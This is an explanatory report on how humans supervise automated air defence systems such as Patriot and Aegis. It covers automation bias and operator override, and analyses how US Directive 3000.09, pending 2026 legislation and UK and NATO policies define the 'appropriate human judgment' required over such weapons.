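# Human control of military AI: what the rules require and how operators' trust, oversight and override are designed

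## What an air defence crew decides and what the machine decides

Human control of military AI covers how people direct, approve or stop the use of force when software does part of the work. Governments have begun to write rules about it, and a US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Armed forces had automated parts of that judgment decades earlier, most of all in air defence. An air defence unit finds aircraft and missiles, works out which are hostile, and shoots those down before they reach what it protects. Modern targets move too fast for people to do all of this by hand.

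*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes early gun crews who managed with little coordination between units, filling the sky with shells and firing at anything that threatened them. Missiles cost too much to use that way. From the mid-1950s, commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or two at most, at each attacker, and to spare friendly fighters in the same sky. Meeting these demands required sorting aircraft, and computers took on more and more of that work.

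Two American systems, Patriot and Aegis, can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Patriot is the Army's ground-based missile system for use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Aegis is the Navy's combat system, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles.

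Operators control a Patriot battery from a cabin called the engagement control station. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) lists three people inside: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator. The officer identifies what the radar has found and decides whether to engage it, and the assistant helps with the information and fires the missile. This division of labour comes from *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), an MIT student project that based it on a newspaper interview. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that on an Aegis ship several qualified sailors share the job of identification alone.

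### From radar contact to result

The U.S. Army field manual *Air and Missile Defense Operations* (2020) divides an engagement into a fixed sequence of steps. The other services follow much the same steps under different names. Suppose an unknown aircraft is flying toward an airfield that a Patriot battery defends.

The radar detects an aircraft or missile without the crew's involvement, but people decide beforehand where to point it. Patriot's radar covers a sector, not the full circle, and the battalion normally assigns that sector. An attacker who comes from another direction can go undetected.

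The system then opens a track, its running record of one detected object, with position, speed and presumed identity. Each further radar return adds to the record. On Aegis, computers merge the reports of several sensors into a single track, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. The radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew watches the display for tracks that look wrong. Aegis also has a drop-track setting, which removes any track that meets preset criteria for clutter, such as weather. Sailors cannot question a track that the software has removed from the display, so this setting can affect what they later decide.

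Identification is harder because friendly and enemy countries may fly the same type of aircraft, and some contacts are decoys. Crews can use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer does not prove that it is hostile, because the aircraft's transponder or the challenger's equipment may be faulty. In a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Navy warned crews about faulty IFF equipment but still told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. The Army's criteria for declaring an aircraft hostile also include the lack of a friendly code, alongside an attack or an attack posture. Crews can also check whether an aircraft is keeping to the routes, altitudes and times agreed for friendly aircraft.

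In manual identification, an operator labels a track friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. In automatic identification, the software assigns the label using the same kinds of evidence. On the Patriot console that Bertuccelli studied, the labels appear as green, amber and red. An operator who doubts a label can send another IFF query, call up the track's flight history or ask the crew of a radar aircraft.

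Next the software ranks the threats. It estimates what each one is heading for, and where and when it would strike. The crew checks that the ranking makes sense, but the priorities behind it come from commanders, who have already listed the places they want to defend with the launchers they have.

Weapon assignment pairs the target with a unit, a launcher and a missile, and with a sensor if the missile needs guidance in flight. The software can do this in moments. People choose the method of fire, usually in advance. A crew may fire one missile, check the result and fire again if necessary, or launch two almost together when time is short. Only the first method gives people a pause in which to reconsider.

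The decision to fire falls under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and within what limits forces may fight. For air defence, these include a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, they fire only at tracks that meet the criteria for hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. A commander can therefore make an unknown aircraft a permitted target by changing the status, without any new evidence about the aircraft.

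A Patriot crew usually does not decide alone whether to fire. For shots at aircraft, the U.S. Army typically requires an order by voice or data link from the engagement authority, the commander who has delegated power to permit an engagement. The operator who fires is therefore often carrying out that commander's decision, which is based partly on information from the crew. Teams with the short-range Avenger system more often fire on their own visual identification.

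Once launched, a Patriot missile flies toward a calculated intercept point and receives corrections by radio, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A "hold fire" order requires the unit to stop even a missile in flight, if technically possible, while a "cease fire" order lets a missile in flight continue to the target. After the intercept attempt, the operator or the system assesses the result, and the sequence starts again if the target has survived.

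### Semi-automatic and automatic operation

Both systems let a crew choose how much of the sequence to automate, and Kahn and colleagues compare the choices. A "doctrine" on Aegis is a set of rules that sailors can activate in the software.

| What the crew has handed over | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | What remains for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in identification | Manual identification | Manual identification | Weigh the evidence and label each track |
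| Labelling of tracks | Automatic identification | IFF and identification doctrines | Notice and correct a wrong label |
| Selection of threatening targets | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Fire, or withhold fire |
| Selection and firing | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Stop the engagement, or let it run |

If the crew does nothing, the system launches no missile in the semi-automatic engagement setting, but in the automatic setting it launches one if the target meets the set parameters.

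Writers on autonomous weapons describe the same difference in terms of a loop. A human is *in* the loop if the system cannot fire until a person approves the particular engagement, *on* the loop if it fires unless a supervising person stops it, and *out of* the loop if nobody can approve or stop the engagement. These positions match three levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves (in the loop), at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto (on the loop), and at level 10 it acts and ignores the operator (out of the loop). Manufacturers use the terms more loosely. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has advertised "man-in-the-loop (human) override", although a person who can only override is on the loop.

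A Patriot crew can change the division of work between human and machine in the middle of a battle. According to Hawley and colleagues, that division shifts in real time when an operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode, and the operator can switch back. The crew can also give an "engage hold" order, which stops the system from automatically firing at a specified target while it stays in automatic mode for the others. Whether Patriot is a "human in the loop" weapon therefore depends on how its crew has set it at the time.

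The identification setting is separate from the engagement setting, so a crew may combine automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement. The operator then approves every shot, but the software labels which tracks are hostile. This happened in some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents of 2003, when a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. In the Army field manual, "autonomous operations" refers to a unit's communications rather than its level of automation. It means that the unit has lost all contact with its headquarters, so its commander takes full responsibility for firing.

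Crews have reasons to prefer automatic operation. They may have only minutes to act, since Bertuccelli gives the Iraqi Al Samoud missile a flight time of three to four minutes. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. However, Bertuccelli also quotes the MIT professor Ted Postol, who thought the interception rate might be as low as zero. Missing a missile also looks worse than mistakenly shooting at a friendly aircraft, since Bertuccelli estimates that the first could kill thousands of people and the second fewer than ten. That reasoning may hold for a fighter with a crew of one or two, but not for an airliner. In 1988 an Aegis ship's crew shot down an airliner and killed nearly 300 people.

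### Supervising the machine

In either mode the crew's work is supervisory control, Sheridan's term for operators instructing a computer and receiving information from it while it runs the process. A Patriot operator adjusts settings, reads symbols and steps in when something looks wrong, rather than aiming as a gunner does. The crew does much of its work before any target appears. Drzymala and colleagues divide the air defence job into several abilities: understanding how the mission, the system's settings and the crew's roles fit together, setting up the system accordingly, reading its data correctly, responding, and adapting when conditions change.

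The same researchers interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight known problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought ranked second to last, with a score of 3.0. Warrant officers who specialise in the system worried more about this problem than other soldiers did. The groups were too small for a statistical test, but the researchers suspected that soldiers who know the system better are more likely to see how it could mislead them.

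Uncritical acceptance of this kind is a form of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An operator may follow wrong advice, such as by firing at a red symbol while a second sensor shows an airliner on its usual route, or may overlook an incoming missile because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which an operator rejects a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, after two false alarms in a week, an operator might dismiss a third warning that is correct. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which trust was slow to recover after automation had failed.

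Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. If tests show that the software recognises ballistic missiles well and aircraft poorly, a crew with calibrated trust accepts the missile labels quickly and checks the aircraft labels against another source. People are not naturally good at calibrating their trust, according to War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*.

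### Systems that only recommend

The same errors can arise with software that has no weapon attached. A decision support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Before Patriot, the Army had Missile Minder, a command computer that recommended which unit should engage which threat. Patriot's designers put that kind of decision logic into the weapon itself. When software only recommends, someone has to pass its advice to a separate weapon, which gives another person a chance to catch a mistake. Patriot lacks that handover because the target appears on the same console as the engage button.

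The distinction between software that advises and software that fires is less clear than it sounds, though it matters a good deal in law because most weapons rules do not directly cover software that only advises. Operators could let Missile Minder generate the commands for an air battle automatically, and Patriot in semi-automatic mode only recommends until someone presses the button. Systems that reduce mental load also encourage people to hand over their judgment, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Removing a system's ability to fire does not solve that problem, though it may relieve the time pressure. A staff officer with a list of recommended ground targets may have hours where a Patriot crew has seconds, although a long enough list will still leave little time for each target.

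### When an approval counts as a decision

*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) describes a medical case in which required human approval became routine and failed to prevent harm. A treatment machine kept halting with poorly explained error messages, and its operators had to press "P" to proceed. They did so dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the messages rarely indicated a real fault. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator pressed the key several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

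An air defence operator needs to know what the system tends to get wrong and have the authority to refuse a shot. The display has to show the evidence behind a label, such as the IFF reply, speed and flight history, because a red symbol alone gives the operator no basis for disagreeing. The operator also needs time, which is the scarcest of these. In Bertuccelli's rough figures for a missile engagement, detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20. Between those steps, the officer has 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the likely impact point and the target's identity. These figures are a student's estimates and only illustrative, but the human check is the only step in them that can shrink. Anyone who designs or inspects such a system has to ask whether the operator could find a reason to refuse, given the display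 and the seconds available, and still have time to act on it.

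## Finding out what United States rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It does not specify how many seconds an operator must have to refuse a shot, or what evidence the display must show. It is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A reviewer has to begin with its definitions, because a weapon's class determines whose approval it needs.

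### Definitions and exclusions

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, even though they are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the system has failed.

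A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile at the end of its flight, but the operator must decide which targets to engage.

These classes roughly match the positions in, on and out of the loop, but a semi-autonomous weapon can leave the person with less to do than "in the loop" suggests. An operator who selects a flight of eight aircraft makes one decision covering eight engagements, and the software may choose when to fire each shot. The classification also does not depend on how well the operator decides. During some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was operating with automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement. That combination is semi-autonomous under these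 definitions, because software may identify potential targets as long as a person picks the one to engage.

The most important distinction for new weapons comes from the directive's definition of a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. If an operator sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model inside a marked area, no person has selected the targets under the directive's definition, so the weapon is autonomous.

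Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. This classification depends partly on how people use the missile. If a crew fires it at a lone warship in open sea, the warship is the only ship the seeker can detect, but in a crowded strait the same missile might home in on a ferry.

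These definitions have not settled the debate over what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

The Department of Defense also lists what the directive does not cover:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone
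- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The omission of mines is striking because a mine can kill someone years after the last human decision about it. The final item also leaves a gap, because it excludes most software that only advises.

### Requirements for every covered weapon

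The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a human in the loop, and that phrase appears nowhere in it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence authorization act, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service on this point. On her reading, the directive requires broader human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. For example, a person might study the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

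The word "commanders" supports that reading. For a Patriot battery in automatic mode, the required judgment could be exercised in switching to that mode, choosing the sector and setting the weapons control status, all before any target appears, and the operator at the console may add very little to it.

The Department of Defense also requires evidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, where AI is involved, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. After any change made following the first operational tests, the weapon must be tested again to show that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The military services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. These requirements set no pass mark. The tests must give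 "sufficient confidence", and the department aims to reduce the chance and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging.

A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This is one of the few places where the directive prescribes what a machine must do. However, the commander sets the limits, and nothing prevents them from being broad. "Inside this valley, for the next 20 minutes" and "anywhere in the sector, for the length of the deployment" could both pass. A reviewer can at least ask where the crew enters the limits, whether the software enforces them and what happens when the weapon reaches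 them.

The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications. Under the 2012 version, if the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform failed or weakened, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The current version mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", alongside jamming, spoofing, software errors and human error. An autonomous weapon that loses its link may therefore continue while it is within its limits, but it must stop once it reaches them because it cannot obtain an operator's input.

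Two glossary entries, read together, set a stricter rule for supervised weapons. One requires that operators be able to end an engagement even during a failure, and the other includes degraded communications in its definition of "failure". Suppose a battery's supervisor is 50 kilometres away and sends the stop command over a radio link that an enemy can jam. If the battery keeps firing when the link drops, it arguably does not qualify as operator-supervised and could lose an exemption from senior review.

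The Department of Defense requires displays and controls to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources.

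These requirements address the danger that a crew does not know which mode the weapon is in. But a console can report the weapon's status fully without showing the evidence for labeling a target hostile. The requirement for explainable technology could cover that evidence if "relevant personnel" includes the operator during an engagement, but the term could equally mean an engineer who reads the logs a week later.

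The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. For AI functions, the department's ethical principles also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

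### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense requires approval from three senior officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and again before it is fielded, unless an exemption applies. The first approval comes from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group of officials, lawyers and testers supports the reviewers and can advise whether a weapon needs review.

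For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a fixed decision point in American weapons buying. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. A laboratory can therefore build and try out an early prototype without senior approval. Taking that prototype to war would count as fielding, however the department bought it.

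The officials look for different evidence in the two reviews. Before development, they verify that the design has the capabilities people need to exercise appropriate judgment, that it will keep to limits of time and area, and that its targeting logic and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also look for test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need a demonstration that the system, its interface, its doctrine and its training together allow appropriate judgment. Testing must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, a monitoring regime must be in place, and the legal review must be complete. The fielding review is more useful for judging human control because it covers the trained crew as well as the machine.

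A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so "substantially" that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive leaves "substantially" to judgment, which is awkward for software that developers retrain often. Test results are needed to tell whether a model retrained with another month of radar data is a routine update or a different weapon.

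The exemptions matter more in practice for air defence than the review does. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed sites or vehicles against sudden or mass attack, when they select and engage only materiel targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
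4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone.

The second exemption, the broadest for present purposes, covers the defence of installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft with people in them against attacks that are "time-critical" or attempt to saturate the defence. Networked defence also qualifies, so the weapon need not be beside what it protects. The exemption is understandable, because a crew that has to approve a shot at each of 30 incoming missiles may die while doing so. But it means that the weapons whose crews have the least time to think can be exempt from the department's most senior check on human judgment.

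The exemption's restriction to "materiel" targets does not limit automatic fire to missiles and drones. The directive relies on the department's general dictionary, which defines the word broadly as military equipment, so an attacking aircraft would seem to qualify even with a pilot inside. The restriction does exclude a gun that automatically fires at soldiers on foot.

Exempt weapons are excused only from the senior review. The requirements on judgment, testing, interfaces and training still apply, and so does the ordinary approval process for buying weapons. The department's acquisition guidance must require officials to document their decision that an exemption applies, ideally before development and again before fielding. A reviewer who doubts an exemption can start by requesting that document. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes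 it outside the exemption.

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. The waiver covers the two approvals and the list of things the officials must verify. The basic requirement to design for appropriate human judgment, the need for an understandable interface, the testing rules and the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews all still apply, because they are in other parts of the directive.

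Basumallik and colleagues describe a section of the 2026 authorization act that requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver in writing within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and it must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and its expected duration. Earlier acts require annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. Basumallik and colleagues note that the department need not notify the committees again if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and they propose requiring it to report extensions.

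### Classifying four systems

The table shows how the Department of Defense definitions apply to the two Patriot engagement modes and three other systems if each works as its makers intend.

| System and use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic engagement | Used as a semi-autonomous weapon | Automatic mode prevents use of the semi-autonomous exemption |
| Patriot, automatic engagement, defending an air base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt as defence of a crewed site |
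| Close-in gun on a crewed warship, automatic fire at missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt as defence of a crewed vessel |
| Loitering munition that searches an area and picks its own targets | Autonomous | Required before development and before fielding |
| Stand-alone program that recommends targets | Not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

Patriot shows why a reviewer has to classify the whole weapon as well as the mode in use. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only to those with no autonomous mode, and Patriot has one. Even a battery that stays in semi-automatic mode throughout its deployment is therefore, for the purposes of review, an autonomous weapon that relies on the exemption for defending crewed sites. That exemption clearly fits a battery defending an air base, but it fits one defending a city less clearly because the directive does not define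 "installation". If a commander moved the battery forward and set it to automatic to ambush enemy aircraft, with no site or crewed vehicle to defend, the exemption would not apply and the commander would need approval.

A close-in gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. It uses radar to find, track and shoot at them seconds before they would hit. It counts as operator-supervised only if sailors can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which is hard to show when a burst is over before anyone has understood what is happening. A stop button alone is weak evidence that they can. The navy would have a better case if sailors could see a friendly helicopter approaching the gun's field of fire and hold fire before the gun began to track it. If a reviewer concluded that no sailor could intervene in time, the gun would no longer count as supervised and would lose the exemption.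 On an uncrewed vessel, the same gun would need the exemption for defending such vessels, and its supervisor would depend on a data link.

Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find something to attack. One that picks its own targets becomes operator-supervised if it has an abort button, but it is not exempt from review, because the exemptions for lethal supervised weapons cover only defence. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one vehicle on the video and sends the munition at it. Many products could offer both settings and, like Patriot, would then count as autonomous for the purposes of review.

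A program that makes recommendations is classified differently once engineers build it into a weapon. The software that ranks threats on a Patriot console is part of a weapon system, so the directive's rules on testing and interfaces apply to it. A program on a headquarters computer could rank ground targets by similar methods and fall outside the directive, even if officers pass its list straight to an artillery unit.

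### The dispute over "appropriate levels of human judgment"

In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, American officials defended the phrase on the ground that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. They called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. They also argued that control does not guarantee judgment, since an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the system recommends has control over every strike but exercises hardly any judgment.

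The example of air defence supports their point. A rule that a person must approve every shot would do little for an operator who has ten seconds to decide and a red symbol to go on. An officer who has spent the morning studying civilian flight routes and then sets tight limits on automatic fire may exercise more judgment, even though the machine fires by itself.

When the department reissued the directive in 2023, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that the phrase was still undefined. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes that it has no clear definition. The objection is serious because the department both builds the weapons and decides what is appropriate for them. As weapons get faster, officials could accept less and less human involvement without breaking the rule. Many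 states and campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control, though "meaningful" also needs a definition.

The directive's rules on limits, interfaces, training and review give the phrase some of its content. A weapon that exceeds its time limit, or whose crew has no training, breaches the directive whatever "appropriate" means. But much of the surrounding text relies on similar terms, such as "sufficient confidence", "acceptable levels" and "appropriate care". The senior officials could work out the meaning case by case, as judges do with "reasonable", but judges publish their reasons, and the directive doesn't require the officials to publish their decisions. Congress does receive reports, but an engineer on the next programme may learn little from them.

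Two reviewers could disagree about the same Patriot battery in automatic mode. One might find appropriate judgment because a qualified commander chose the mode, the sector and the weapons control status, and knew the risks. The other might find too little because the operator had ten seconds and no access to the flight history. Both could cite the directive, and its text does not settle the disagreement. The critics are therefore right that the phrase does not work as a test by itself. But a single fixed level of human judgment would not necessarily work better, because a level strict enough for a loitering munition could leave a ship defenceless.

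A reviewer can narrow the gap by requiring the programme to state which decisions people make, who makes each one, when, with what information and with how much time. A test could disprove a statement such as "The tactical control officer decides whether to override a hostile label, with the IFF reply and flight history on screen and at least 15 seconds to decide", but not "Operators exercise appropriate judgment". The directive supports this approach because someone must demonstrate before fielding that the crew and the machine together allow the required judgment.

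### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 directive already contained the central phrase, the three classes and the two approvals. In 2023 the department added a limit on geographic area to the existing limit on time, incorporated its AI ethical principles, set up the working group and included a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review. It also widened the exemptions to cover networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles, and removed the rule on lost communications. The revision made the process clearer but did not give the operator a more direct role in firing.

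### The position in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the Secretary of Defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the update is meant to reflect fast-changing AI capabilities and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording concerns obedience to commanders, and it neither requires a person to approve each engagement nor removes the standard of appropriate human judgment.

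The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The paragraph numbers and exemptions of the 2023 text may therefore be out of date, and any later version should appear on the department's directives website. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo that gives some reason to expect a lighter process. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment". The memo does not amend the directive, but it may influence how officials use words like "acceptable".

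The Senate Armed Services Committee took the opposite approach in its draft of the 2027 defence authorization act. It finished the draft on June 10, a few months after a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in which the directive was prominent. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee thus proposed to put the department's own disputed phrase into law. It also tried to make the phrase more specific, as the comparison below shows. The Senate column draws on the Arms Control Association's account.

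| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A condition of some exemptions | Systems must allow supervision by human operators |
| Termination | Procedures to deactivate functions; a stop or new operator input when limits run out | Systems must include methods to intervene or terminate |
| Manual fallback | No specific rule | Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control |
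| Information for the operator | Transparent feedback on system status | Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data |
| Records | Auditable technology and data sources | Systems must keep records of target selection data and logic |
| Incidents | Monitoring by the services | A repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Senior review | Department policy | The existing process becomes law |

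The rules on supervision could change the most. Under the directive, a weapon may operate with nobody able to stop it, as long as the senior officials approve. A law requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it would be hard to reconcile with a munition that flies beyond radio range and picks its own targets. Much would depend on the wording, including whether "allow for supervision" means throughout the flight or only until launch.

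The benefit of manual control is less certain. If identification software began to mislabel aircraft, the crew could return to labelling tracks by hand. Manual control might hardly help in a mass missile attack, since the crew would have chosen automatic fire because manual control could not keep up. Crews may also be falsely reassured by a fallback they have never practised at realistic speed.

The records and the repository would probably help reviewers most. After a mistaken shot, investigators need to know what evidence the software used and what the operator saw. A requirement to keep targeting data and logic would preserve at least the software's evidence. Near misses are useful to study because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. The committee made the department's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons perform as expected, but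 the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Much of the text follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee also drew on one by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's bill defines the phrase in terms of what a human is able to do with respect to a weapon system. Under that definition, naming a responsible officer after an accident would not be enough if the weapon's design had prevented that officer from influencing the result.

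The House's lighter draft would give the department a year to update its policy, rather than the 90 days in the president's memorandum, and would require procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and terminates each use of force. This would at least prevent the commander from blaming the operator and the operator from blaming the software. According to Basumallik and colleagues, neither draft resolves every issue in the directive. The Senate text does not directly mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still use it once the standards became law.

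The Senate draft also provides for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, whose tasks include training, doctrine and force generation, according to the Arms Control Association. The command could change who writes a crew's procedures, but those tasks do not alter the standard of human judgment or the list of officials who approve a weapon.

Negotiators from both chambers then merged the Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill with the version the House passed on July 22, and the committee released the negotiated text on December 8, 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on the day of that release. Its section headings include standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels,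 and both may increase the number of systems that need classifying.

The June draft cannot show which safeguards the negotiators kept. The relevant provisions in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) are section 1647, on policy for autonomous weapons, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. A reviewer has to look for their substance in the final act, where they may have different numbers or weaker verbs, or be missing. For example, "shall ensure" would bind a programme office, while a request for a report on the same subject would not require it to change its console.

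## Comparing the rules of other states and international bodies

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US Department of Defense. Dutch and German crews also operate Patriot, using much the same consoles, but they follow their own governments' rules, principles those governments agreed in NATO, and the law of war. Most of these texts are shorter than the American directive and give engineers less guidance on what to build. They also differ on whether the judgment that counts is the operator's, the commander's or that of an official who approved the design years earlier.

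### National and alliance policies

In its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the UK Ministry of Defence says that weapons that identify, select and attack targets are unacceptable without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide that involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation. An officer who sets the area, period and type of target beforehand may therefore satisfy the policy even if nobody could stop an individual shot. The ministry set no minimum level of involvement, and its reasoning resembles the American argument that the right kind of control differs from case to case.

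British policy requires more explanation. The people responsible for a system must be able to state how humans control it and the limits of that control. A programme office that wrote "the operator can override" would also have to write down when the operator cannot, for instance because the software launches within two seconds of labelling a track.

In 2024 the ministry turned its principles into instructions in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, binds people inside the ministry and the armed forces but is not law. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout defence, so it covers software that Directive 3000.09 would not, such as a program that ranks targets on a headquarters computer. Defence organisations have to name a senior officer accountable for responsible AI, and project teams have to assess ethical risks over the system's whole life.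 Each team still has to decide what human involvement suits the context.

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability matters most for an operator because it calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO leaves its members to put the principles into practice, so they affect the design of an operator's console only once a government writes them into a contract or test plan.

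More than 50 states have endorsed the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of AI and that people should be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and guard against automation bias. The declaration covers decision support systems as well as weapons. It is weak on the decision to fire, because a state can follow every measure without having a person approve or watch any engagement. The first version included a measure to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision omitted it.

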